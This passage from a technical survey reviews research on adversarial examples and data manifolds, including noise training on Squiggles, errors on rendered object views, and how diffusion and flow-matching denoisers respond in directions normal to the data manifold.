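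Squiggles therefore gives stronger evidence than the angles measured on FONTS or CIRCLES. It compares what an attacker can achieve with and without being restricted to the manifold, and random directions alone don't produce a difference between the two.

### Squiggles: training with pixel noise

Kindermans and Staats next trained the network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. Accuracy under the pixel attack of length 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary test errors, but a few curves far from the boundary still had adversarial examples.

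They describe the noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked images now lie inside it. The noise has an expected length of 4.8, which is 32 times the length of the attack, but it is spread over 3,600 dimensions. In any single direction the noise is typically 0.08, about half the attack's length of 0.15. Almost all noisy images lie about 4.8 from the clean image, so the network hardly ever trains on an image only 0.15 away. The noise probably works by flattening the network's response around the data, much as it shrinks the normal weights of a linear model, rather than by showing the network examples of attacked images.

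The earlier attacks spread a checkerboard pattern over the image, but those that still succeeded against the noise-trained network concentrated on a small, meaningful part of the curve. Kindermans and Staats used the generator to split these attacks into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and report that most of the power came from the off-manifold part.

They give no number for this. A random perturbation would also have at least 94.5% of its squared length off the manifold, so "most" may be no more than chance. The finding is still a useful warning about judging attacks by eye. For instance, fading the line where the curve nearly touches itself would look meaningful, even though moving the curve's points can't produce exactly that change.

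### Squiggles at twice the resolution

To test whether the results held for larger images, Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 × 120, which roughly quadruples the codimension but leaves the curves unchanged. Accuracy without an attack rose to 99.59%, and the strongest latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. The network trained without noise was more vulnerable to pixel-space attacks than at the lower resolution.

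With noise training, accuracy under an attack of length 0.15 was 96.50%, compared with 92.84% at the lower resolution. However, Kindermans and Staats argue that an image with four times as many pixels needs an attack twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount. At length 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, so by this standard the larger images were slightly less robust.

That conclusion depends on how the attack is scaled between resolutions. The line stays about one pixel wide at both resolutions, so doubling the resolution roughly doubles the number of bright pixels instead of quadrupling it, and the length of the image vector grows by a factor of about √2. An attack scaled by the same factor would have a length of about 0.21, and accuracy under it would lie between 88.52% and 96.50%. The result at the lower resolution falls within that range, so the experiment doesn't settle whether noise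 training gets worse with dimension.

Kindermans and Staats do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack. A network may therefore need ever more data to learn the right answer there. This argument has the same weakness as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's covering argument. The practical evidence for the doubts about scaling is better, since noise training was much less effective in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Squiggles training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet and had perfect labels, whereas many photographs have several defensible labels. Kindermans and Staats predict that a larger and cleaner ImageNet would make noise training somewhat more effective but still leave networks open to adversarial examples.

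### Errors among ordinary views of an object

On Squiggles, errors along the manifold were rare and mostly excusable. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, report the opposite for rendered objects. They rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional models in 11 categories, varying only the camera and the lights for a given object. Ten numbers describe the camera and 11 describe each of up to four lights. All objects have the same plain material, and the background never changes.

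Starting from a correctly classified image, they searched nearby camera or light settings for one that causes an error. The search tries many settings and moves towards the most damaging ones, staying within the range used for training. It uses no gradients, so the hard edges of the objects don't matter.

| Network | Accuracy on random views | Camera search finds an error | Average camera change | Light search finds an error |
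|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |

The first two are convolutional networks designed to be insensitive to shifts of the image. The last three are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

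The differences in the accuracy column explain much of the difference between these results and those on Squiggles. The ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random views, 20 times the error rate of the Squiggles network. If a quarter of the views near a given image were misclassified independently of each other, trying ten of them would find an error 94% of the time. Errors on nearby views are not independent, but they are still easy to find when they are so common. The camera search also almost always succeeds more often on less accurate networks, consistent with the link between test error and on-manifold error that Stutz and colleagues found on FONTS. On Squiggles, where the network's accuracy was 98.75%, the strongest latent attack reduced it by only about 4 percentage points.

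This comparison is between different tasks and architectures, so it can't prove that more data would remove the errors. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would be to train on far more than the 1,000 views of each object that Madan and colleagues rendered, or to run the latent attack on the Squiggles network trained with only 33,000 images.

The camera changes are also not all tiny. The camera's distance from the centre of the scene ranges from 0.5 to 8 units, so each coordinate can vary over 16 units. If the percentages refer to that range, a change of 1.83% is about 0.29 units. That change turns the view by about 4° at a distance of 4 units, but by more than 30° at a distance of 0.5 units.

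Even a barely visible camera movement is a large step in pixel space because hard-edged images have no tangents. Shifting a white disc with a radius of 20 pixels by one pixel on a black background changes the image by a Euclidean distance of about 9, which is 60 times the length of the pixel attack on Squiggles. A camera movement and a pixel attack can both be hard to notice despite this difference in size. An attack budget measured by pixel distance excludes the camera movement, so a network can pass a pixel-based robustness test and still fail on a slightly different view.

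Madan and colleagues argue that their results support the theory that adversarial examples exist because most high-dimensional data lie close to the true boundary between classes. Their rendered scenes are a poor test of this theory because moving a camera around a chair doesn't turn the chair into another object. The path from a correct view to an error therefore crosses no true boundary, although some views may be ambiguous. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between two object categories is hard to define. On Squiggles, where the boundary is well defined, the on-manifold errors tended to lie near it.

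They also tested the theory on non-image data, drawn uniformly from two separate cubes, one for each class. The cubes have the same dimension as the input space, so there are no normal directions. Until the training set passed a critical size, networks with over 99% accuracy still had errors within the cubes, and the search could reach one from nearly every correctly classified point. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised this size almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough. The pattern resembles the results for concentric spheres and supports the view that intrinsic dimension determines how much data a network needs before on-manifold errors become hard to find.

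Initial weights mattered here as well. Madan and colleagues took a robust network in 20 dimensions and retrained it, changing one source of randomness at a time. The search's success rate stayed at 8% with new training data, but rose to 22% with a new random order of training steps and to 99% with new initial weights. No weights are frozen on such data, so the initial weights must affect the errors by changing how training proceeds.

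Later work has extended rendered tests to more realistic scenes and larger networks. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) uses 92 object models under 27 lighting environments and separately varies object pose, object size, camera rotation, viewing angle and occlusion. *Lost in Translation* (2024) used photographs instead and found that shifting one by a single pixel could change the outputs of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two widely used image models. These tests move inputs along the manifold, or very nearly so, and do not measure how networks respond in directions normal to it.

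## Denoising networks trained on known manifolds

When a classifier is trained on clean data, every input lies on the manifold, so the labels don't determine how the network should respond in directions normal to it. A denoising network is trained almost entirely on inputs off the manifold. Each input is a data point x plus random noise in every direction, and the target is x. The training data therefore determine the correct response in the normal directions, and researchers can measure how far a trained network departs from it. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, contain a denoising network.

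### The best possible denoiser

Suppose the data are Gaussian on a k-dimensional subspace, with variance v along each tangent direction, and the noise has variance s² in each of the d input directions. The coordinates are independent, so each one can have its own multiplier a. In a tangent direction the expected squared error is

(1 − a)²v + a²s²,

which is smallest at a = v/(v + s²). In a normal direction the clean coordinate is always zero, so the error is a²s² and the best multiplier is zero. For Gaussian data no nonlinear denoiser does better.

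The Jacobian of the best denoiser therefore has k tangent eigenvalues equal to v/(v + s²), which is close to one when the noise is small, and d − k eigenvalues equal to zero. With v = 1 and s = 0.1, the tangent eigenvalues are 0.990. If the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, the denoiser maps the noisy input (0.8, 0.15) to (0.792, 0). With k = 10 and d = 100, it reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.099.

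If each of the 90 normal directions kept a slope of 0.7 from initialisation, the error would rise by 90 × 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.44, more than four times the ideal error. The term a²s² is the same penalty that normal noise adds in regression, and it is just as weak when s is small.

For data of any shape, the best denoiser f returns the average of the clean points that could have produced the noisy input y. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) uses a general formula in which the Jacobian of f equals the covariance of those clean points divided by s². On a smooth curved manifold with little noise, the plausible clean points spread out by about s in each tangent direction and hardly at all in the normal directions, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are again near one and near zero, respectively.

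Many papers instead study the score, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data. It equals (f(y) − y)/s², so its Jacobian has eigenvalues of −1/(v + s²) in tangent directions and −1/s² in normal ones. At v = 1 and s = 0.1 these are −0.99 and −100. The score therefore changes most in the directions where the denoiser changes least, and a large response in normal directions is correct for a score network.

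### Counting dimensions from the score

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, prove that close to a smooth manifold, the score points directly at the nearest manifold point as the noise goes to zero. They use this to estimate the dimension k of a manifold in d-dimensional space. They make 4d slightly noisy copies of a data point, evaluate the trained score network at each copy and collect the resulting vectors in a matrix. These vectors should span the normal space, so the matrix should have d − k large singular values and k small ones. The position of the largest drop gives the estimate. They repeat this at many data points and take the highest estimate, because most errors underestimate the dimension.

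The network was fully connected for points in 100 dimensions and convolutional for 32 × 32 pixel images. The last column of the table gives the result of probabilistic principal component analysis, which fits a linear subspace.

| Data | True dimension | Estimate from the score | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) | 1 | 1 | 98 |
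| Squares of varying brightness | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Squares of varying brightness | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Squares of varying brightness | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Blobs of varying width | 10 | 12 | 136 |
| Blobs of varying width | 20 | 21 | 264 |
| Blobs of varying width | 100 | 98 | 985 |

The spheres are a weak test of curved geometry. A k-dimensional sphere spans k + 1 dimensions, and both methods returned exactly that number, so a network that had learned only the flat span would have given the same result. The squares stay in fixed positions and change only in brightness, so their images also lie on a flat subspace. The curve and the blobs are much better tests because each spans far more dimensions than its own curved surface has. On these, the linear method failed badly, while the score estimate was off by at most two. Estimators based on distances between neighbouring points did well in low dimensions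 but estimated fewer than 40 dimensions for the 100-dimensional images.

With 100 blobs the drop in the spectrum was less abrupt, and the estimates varied more from one data point to another. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated manifold and to the difficulty of training on it. They also made the drop fade deliberately:

- When they added random errors to the output of a network trained on a 25-dimensional sphere, the drop stayed visible at the right place as long as the errors were less than half as long as the score.
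- When they concentrated the data on one part of a 10-dimensional sphere, the estimate stayed at 10 for moderate concentrations and fell to 7 for the strongest.
- When they blurred the data themselves off the 25-dimensional sphere, the estimate stayed correct only while the blur was slight.

Because the count tolerates random errors, a network can give the right dimension even when its normal and tangent responses are both far from ideal. For example, if the errors are half as long as the score and spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the tangent singular values are about 0.4 times the normal ones, when they should be close to zero.

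*Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) uses manifolds from engineering, the sets of joint settings of a robot arm that satisfy a given constraint. The dimension of each set follows from the mechanics. The score method gave the exact dimension in all 13 cases where it was positive. In the remaining case the allowed settings were isolated points, so the dimension was 0, but the method returned 3. The rule of Stanczuk and colleagues can't return 0 because it places the drop between two singular values, which always leaves at least one below it. A variant that also allows the drop to come after the last singular value gave the right answer.

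### Where the gap opens and where it fades

The Gaussian formula shows how small the noise must be. Suppose some tangent directions have variance 1 and others 0.01. The best denoiser then has these eigenvalues:

| Noise variance s² | Directions of variance 1 | Directions of variance 0.01 | Normal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0 |

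At high noise, all directions look alike. At s² = 0.1, the largest gap separates the two groups of tangent directions, so counting the directions above the gap would miss those with variance 0.01. The count gives the full dimension only when the noise variance is well below the smallest tangent variance.

*Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2024) works out this sequence for randomly chosen subspaces and tests it on trained networks. The data filled a 40-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, with 30 high-variance and 10 low-variance directions, and the network was trained on 200,000 examples. As the noise fell, a gap first separated the 30 high-variance directions from the rest, and a later gap revealed all 40. When the variances of the tangent directions were spread between 0.01 and 1, the intermediate steps merged into a smooth slope,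 and only the final gap could still indicate the subspace's dimension.

On flat data, the network gave the right number of normal directions, but the sizes of its responses along them did not quite match the theory. The exact score has the same slope in all 60, while the network's largest singular values were spread out. Ventura and colleagues suspect that the state of the network at the end of training caused the spread, but they leave the question open. They also usually discarded the largest singular value, which diverged.

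The calculations start from the hidden manifold model but use its linear version, which does not bend. In the only curved dataset, the latent factors are rescaled to length 1, which puts the data on an ellipsoid inside the same 40-dimensional subspace. The gaps opened slightly later for this dataset, and the final one had not fully opened at the lowest noise level. This is only weak evidence about manifolds that bend through the whole input space, because an ellipsoid has just one more normal direction than the subspace that contains it.

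Two papers treat curved manifolds more generally. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) proves that a gap of order 1/s² separates the tangent and normal eigenvalues of the exact score's Jacobian, and that the largest gap gives the correct dimension once the noise is small enough. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) counts the eigenvalues near zero with a soft threshold. The threshold must lie inside the gap, which closes as the noise grows.

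Lowering the noise further doesn't always help with a trained network. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that at zero noise the learned score is typically poor away from the manifold, because training provides few inputs there. It also notes that a learned score's Jacobian is not exactly symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. This is one reason to use a singular value decomposition instead, since singular vectors are always perpendicular.

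Small datasets can make the manifold's dimension look too low. When the noise is very small, the best denoiser for a finite set of training points returns the nearest one. Small changes to the input then don't change the output, so the eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian are all zero, and so is the apparent dimension. *Losing dimensions* (2024) found networks partway to this state. With enough data from a linear subspace, the network's spectrum showed the true dimension. With less data, it showed the true dimension at first and a lower one as the noise fell, which means that some tangent directions had begun to behave like directions normal to the subspace. According to *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026), the rate at which diffusion models learn a distribution depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension and curvature.

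Denoisers trained on enough data agree off the manifold, unlike the classifiers of Goldt and colleagues. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 face images and generated images with each from the same starting noise. The two networks produced nearly identical faces, which did not closely resemble those in either training set. With 100 images or fewer, each network reproduced its own training images. Generation starts far from any face, so the agreement at 100,000 images depends on how the networks respond to inputs far from the data.

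### Normal displacements shrink during generation

In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, a network learns a velocity that carries random points x₀ at time 0 to data points x₁ at time 1 along straight paths, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁. The velocity at a point x is (D(x) − x)/(1 − t), where D is a denoiser that predicts the endpoint. Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, study the version that pairs random points with data points to minimize the total squared distance between them. With this pairing, the ideal denoiser is a proximal operator, a map that finds the best compromise between staying near its input and making a given convex function small.

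They prove that small normal displacements contract. The ideal denoiser's output doesn't respond to a small displacement h normal to the manifold at the endpoint, so only the −x in the velocity changes. The displacement then obeys

dh/dt = −h/(1 − t),

and if it enters at time t₀, a fraction (1 − t)/(1 − t₀) of it remains at time t. A displacement made halfway through is down to 10% at t = 0.95 and 2% at t = 0.99. A tangent displacement instead approaches a nonzero limit and ends as a movement along the manifold.

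The theorem assumes a smooth manifold and a convex function that is smooth along the manifold but has a kink across it. It also assumes the ideal pairing over the whole distribution, but in practice each training batch is paired separately. A second theorem bounds the difference between the trained and ideal paths, under further assumptions and only up to a fixed time before the end.

On a circle in the plane, Fukumizu and colleagues measured the size of the response as well as the number of dimensions. After multiplication by 1 − t, the eigenvalues of the velocity's Jacobian should approach 0 along the circle and −1 across it. In networks trained with batches of 512 or 1,024, the scaled eigenvalue across the circle stayed close to −1 over most of the path. With batches of 16, the contraction was too weak. This is the most direct evidence that a network can learn an almost exact normal response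 when its training inputs lie off the manifold, though the circle has only one normal direction.

They then applied the same test to MNIST, whose true dimension is unknown. At t = 0.98, about 100 of the 784 eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest. Ventura and colleagues also found about 100, and Stanczuk and colleagues' estimates for individual digits range from 66 to 152.

Fukumizu and colleagues also moved points in random directions during generation and recorded how the final images changed. When they moved the starting points, 24 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the changes. When they moved points at t = 0.75, it took 181 directions to account for the same share. They attribute the increase to the shorter time left for contraction.

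The theorem alone doesn't obviously explain the second number. Under the theorem, a normal displacement shrinks to 4% of its size between t = 0.75 and t = 0.99. If displacements along 100 tangent directions kept their full size, what remained in the 684 normal directions would make up only about 1% of the squared change, so 100 directions should be enough to reach 95%. The trained network may contract normal displacements less than the ideal one does, or the digits may vary in more than 100 directions. The initial displacements, of length 2, may also have been too large for a theorem about infinitesimal ones.

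### Discs, and the errors of convolutional networks

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested the normal response on images with a known tangent space. Each image shows a disc that varies in horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, against a background that varies in brightness, so the manifold has five dimensions in a 6,400-dimensional pixel space. They trained a UNet, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, on 100,000 of these images. They added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

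At low noise, the best denoiser projects onto the tangent space. Its Jacobian has five eigenvalues near one, and its squared error is 5s². The trained network's five leading eigenvectors closely matched the five tangent directions. But other eigenvalues that should have been near zero were not, and their eigenvectors were wave patterns along the edge of the disc and across the background.

Each leftover eigenvalue λ in a normal direction lets through noise with squared size λ²s². A hundred such directions with eigenvalues of only 0.2 would add 4s² and nearly double the ideal error. Estimating the dimension from the largest drop in the eigenvalues could still give five for such a spectrum, so convolutional networks can pass the dimension tests on squares and blobs while letting through noise they should remove.

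The number of leftover eigenvalues grew as the noise fell, so the network's error shrank more slowly than s². The manifold's curvature alone can't explain this, because with less noise the plausible clean images occupy a smaller, flatter piece of the manifold, which should bring the number of sizeable eigenvalues down towards five.

Weak training pressure at low noise is a more likely contributor. An excess error of 4s² adds a hundred times less to the training loss at s = 0.04 than at s = 0.4, and this network handled all noise levels without receiving the noise level as an input. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a similar explanation for a simpler dataset, a single photograph of a face at varying brightness. Those images lie on a straight ray, so the ideal denoiser's Jacobian has one nonzero eigenvalue. The Jacobian of a different convolutional network again had extra nonzero eigenvalues,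 with wave-patterned eigenvectors. That network's error stayed at a roughly constant multiple of the ideal error over most noise levels and levelled off only at the lowest, where the training loss gives errors little weight.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues' main explanation is that convolutional networks favour wave patterns that follow the shapes in an image. Such patterns are known to be nearly optimal for images made of smooth regions with smooth edges, and on these images the same type of network improved at the best possible rate as the noise fell. The architecture and the amount of training were therefore enough for near-optimal denoising when the data suited them.

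As a further control, Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied one fixed random permutation to the pixels of 100,000 faces. The permutation preserves all distances between images, so the manifold keeps its shape and the best possible denoiser has the same error. A fully connected network with independently drawn initial weights would learn equally well from both versions. The convolutional network performed much worse on the shuffled faces, and its eigenvalues decayed more slowly. Its errors therefore depend on how the manifold is oriented relative to the pixel grid, which neither the intrinsic dimension nor the codimension describes.

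## How well the findings hold for natural images and text

### What natural data change

Photographs and film reviews have no known generator, so researchers cannot split directions exactly into tangent and normal ones. Several simplifications that made the constructed datasets easy to analyse also no longer apply.

Data on a linear subspace have zero variance in the normal directions. Natural images vary a little in almost every direction, if only because cameras round each pixel's brightness to one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. Noise with standard deviation s changes the weights of a linear model on a time scale of 1/s², which is about 780,000 here, so rounding errors alone would barely change the weights. Texture and sensor noise are larger and change them faster. Whether a direction can be treated as having zero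 variance therefore depends on how long the network trains.

The intrinsic dimension of natural data is uncertain and probably varies across the data. For MNIST, Goldt and colleagues used an estimate of about 14, while estimates from diffusion models ranged from 66 to 152 for individual digits. If 10% of a gradient's squared length is tangent to the manifold, that share is more than five times the random baseline when the dimension k is 14, but about half the baseline when k is 152.

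The surface also bends and has kinks, because edges move and objects cover one another. Classes can touch too, since a handwritten 4 can change gradually into a 9, so no fixed distance separates all 4s from all 9s. On CIRCLES and PLANES, by contrast, the classes were 2 apart, so any change in the network's answer within a distance of 1 had to be an error.

### Principal components of natural images

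Melamed and colleagues support their subspace assumption by measuring how much variance the leading principal components explain. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input coordinates, 98 components explain 90% of the variance and 216 explain 95%. For MNIST, with 784 coordinates, the figures are 86 and 153.

In CIFAR-10, the first 216 principal components contain 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% is spread over the other 2,856 directions. Each of these directions has on average about 1/500 of the variance of one of the first 98, so gradient descent on a linear model would still train the weights along them, but about 500 times more slowly. The remaining 5% also accounts for a sizeable distance. Distance scales with the square root of variance, so an image typically lies 22% as far from the 216-component subspace as from the average image.

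Principal components also describe the linear span of the data, which can have many more dimensions than the manifold. In tests by Stanczuk and colleagues, images of ten blobs needed 136 components, although only the ten widths varied. The figures for CIFAR-10 and MNIST therefore do not show that the data lie exactly in a subspace, or what their intrinsic dimension is.

### Photographs moved onto a known manifold

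Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, replaced natural photographs with generated approximations that lie on a known manifold. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad categories of ImageNet, then trained a StyleGAN, a network that generates images from latent factors, on the training photographs. For every photograph, they searched for the latent factors whose generated image matched it best, measured by pixel differences and a perceptual similarity score. The generated images, with the labels of the originals, form On-Manifold ImageNet.

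Every image in this dataset lies exactly on the generator's surface. Lin and colleagues used this property to compare two attacks on ResNet-50 networks. The pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and the latent attack could change each latent factor by up to 0.02. Adversarial training used the same limits.

| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Original photographs |
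|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 67.21% |
| Adversarial, pixel attack | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 71.08% |
| Adversarial, latent attack | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 73.88% |
| Adversarial, both attacks | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 74.72% |

Training on latent attacks improved accuracy on the manifold but left the network with no defence against the pixel attack. Stutz and colleagues found the same on FONTS, where training with more data from the manifold removed errors there but hardly changed how the network responded to inputs off the manifold. This is the clearest case of a result carrying over from simple rendered images to images with the texture of photographs.

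The latent attack seems to affect the ordinary network very differently here than on Squiggles, where it left accuracy at 94.8%. One likely reason is that the network made more errors here even without an attack, with an error rate of 25% compared with about 1% on Squiggles. On FONTS and the rendered objects, too, errors on the manifold were easier to find for less accurate networks. Another possible reason is that changing StyleGAN's latent factors by 0.02 might make some images no longer fit their labels, and nobody can recompute the label of a generated photograph as the Squiggles program could for a curve.

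Redrawing also changes which directions are normal. If the generator can't fully reproduce the detail in fur or grass, that detail becomes a normal direction of the new dataset, even though real photographs vary along it and it may help to identify the object. The last column of the table gives some idea of the difference. The ordinary network's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower on the original test images than on the redrawn ones, compared with 2.2 points lower after adversarial training on pixels. A network trained on a simpler, one-step latent attack lost only 1.6 points, from 80.77% to 79.15%, without training on any pixel attacks. So the redrawn images still contain enough information for a network to learn to recognise the originals, and part of the ordinary network's loss comes from its sensitivity to the difference between the two.

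Training on both attacks improved accuracy under some attacks not used in training. Under simulated fog, accuracy on the redrawn images was 31.78%, compared with 19.76% after training on the pixel attack alone, and the advantage was similar on the original photographs. All these results are accuracies under attack. A more direct test of the synthetic findings would be to use exact tangents from the generator to split the network's gradient into parts along and perpendicular to the manifold.

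### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, use unmodified photographs and estimate the manifold around them. In their model, the decision boundary first moves very close to the whole image manifold during a fast "clinging" phase of training. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly to one side or the other so that each training image ends up on the correct side. If the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, a shallow dimple is enough for a confident classification, but every image then also has an adversarial example a short distance away in that direction.

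They demonstrated both phases with a two-layer network of 4,000 hidden units, trained on a line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions. The theorem that training leaves the normal weights at their initial values doesn't apply to the plane in their example, because it lies at height 0.5 rather than zero. Training therefore uses the vertical weights as biases, as in the model of Haldar and colleagues. But an offset enlarges the linear span of flat data by only one dimension. With 1,000 normal directions, training could build a steep slope along one of them, and the other 999 would keep their initial slopes. The low-dimensional examples have only one normal direction, so they can't show whether fragility comes from a slope built by training or from the initial slopes.

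Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary while a ResNet50 trained. The distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the boundary following the manifold but doesn't show that it does, because the distance was already small before training and they measured it in whichever direction was shortest.

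### Estimated tangents on three image datasets

Their more specific test uses autoencoders. They changed each latent factor of an image slightly, decoded the results and took the span of the differences as the tangent space. Then they attacked the image with projected gradient descent and split the perturbation into its tangent and normal parts. They also repeated the attack using only tangent directions and then only normal ones. The table converts their length ratios into shares of squared length and adds the values expected for random directions.

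| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factors / pixel values | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Tangent share of the attack's squared length | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| The same for a random direction | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the tangent part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of tangent attack, as a multiple of the unrestricted one | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
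| The same for a random subspace | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length of normal attack, as a multiple of the unrestricted one | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| The same for a random subspace | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Distance from image to its autoencoded version, in lengths of the unrestricted attack | 2 | 26 | 260 |

Shamir and colleagues conclude that networks mainly use off-manifold directions to switch their answers, because the tangent part of an attack has little effect. But when an attack follows the gradient and the network is nearly linear over the attack's length, the tangent part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The figures of 8%, 4% and 2% therefore almost repeat the second row, which is close to chance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the tangent part is nearly four times larger than chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because even a linear classifier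 can do well on MNIST.

The attack lengths support the same conclusion. Normal attacks were almost as short as unrestricted ones, but attacks would be that short in any subspace containing at least 96% of all directions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where tangent attacks had to be longer than expected by chance, by about a quarter.

The last row of the table makes even these comparisons doubtful. The autoencoders reproduce the images so roughly that, on ImageNet, the distance between the reconstructed image and the original is 260 times the length of the attack. Shamir and colleagues compute the tangent space at the reconstructed image and apply it at the original, but the tangent space of a curved manifold can change a lot over that distance. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was also trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks.

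Still, the estimated tangents capture changes that people recognise. When an attack turned an 8 into a 2, its tangent part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When another turned a plane into a ship, the tangent part coloured the grass blue. The normal parts looked like noise around the object.

### Do the normal directions of natural images carry labels?

Shamir and colleagues also apply their model to a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In a simplified version, someone trains a network to tell cats from guacamole, attacks every training image so that the network gives the other answer, and relabels each image with that wrong answer. A second network trained only on these images classifies many unaltered cats correctly, even though every cat in its training set was labelled guacamole.

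In the dimpled manifold model, the first network's decision boundary runs a small distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves the cats to 2ε below the manifold and the guacamoles to 2ε above it. The second network's boundary first moves close to these displaced images, then bends back toward the manifold by ε to fit their new labels. This puts it where the first boundary was, so the second network classifies unaltered cats as cats.

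Shamir and colleagues' account depends on the second boundary staying close to the displaced images. A flat boundary along the original manifold would also separate these images and would be twice as far from them, but the unaltered images would then lie on the boundary and have no clear class. The account is supported by a diagram, without a measurement of where the second boundary lies.

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people overlook. If so, some very low-variance directions in natural images carry information about the label, like the beak in the example of birds and insects. The label-free normal directions of CIRCLES would then be a poor model for these natural directions, and a network that responded to them would be using the data correctly, though riskily. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary.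 Telling them apart would require knowing which low-variance directions carry information about the label, which is hard to establish for photographs but can easily be built into a constructed dataset.

### Attacks through learned generators

Stutz and colleagues repeated their FONTS tests with learned manifolds for handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA). According to Shamir and colleagues, the adversarial examples were again off the manifold, and on-manifold errors were generalisation errors. Lin and colleagues add that training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on these datasets too. The caution about random perturbations on FONTS also applies here.

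*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Its first attack method, like the one used on On-Manifold ImageNet, changes the latent factors of a learned generator. The table gives accuracy under the strongest version of each attack.

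| Dataset | Training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, pixel attack | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, pixel attack | 50.18% | 8.51% |

For ordinary networks, only the CIFAR-10 results support the claim, with a difference of two percentage points. On MNIST, the pixel attack did better. Xiao and colleagues also list ImageNet results, where the two attacks were about equally effective, but all but one of these figures match those of Lin and colleagues, so they don't count as a separate test. The large differences for adversarially trained networks are to be expected, since these networks were trained against one attack and tested with another.

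Their results also show that on-manifold training does not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training on latent attacks reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.80% to 78.93%. Lin and colleagues redrew their test images with the same generator, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 images contain detail that a generator may leave out. This could explain the difference.

The second method confines a perturbation of limited Euclidean length to the principal components of the image's class, without using a generator. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12% when the attack could use the 500 components with the most variance, and to 22% when it could use the 500 with the least. An unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%.

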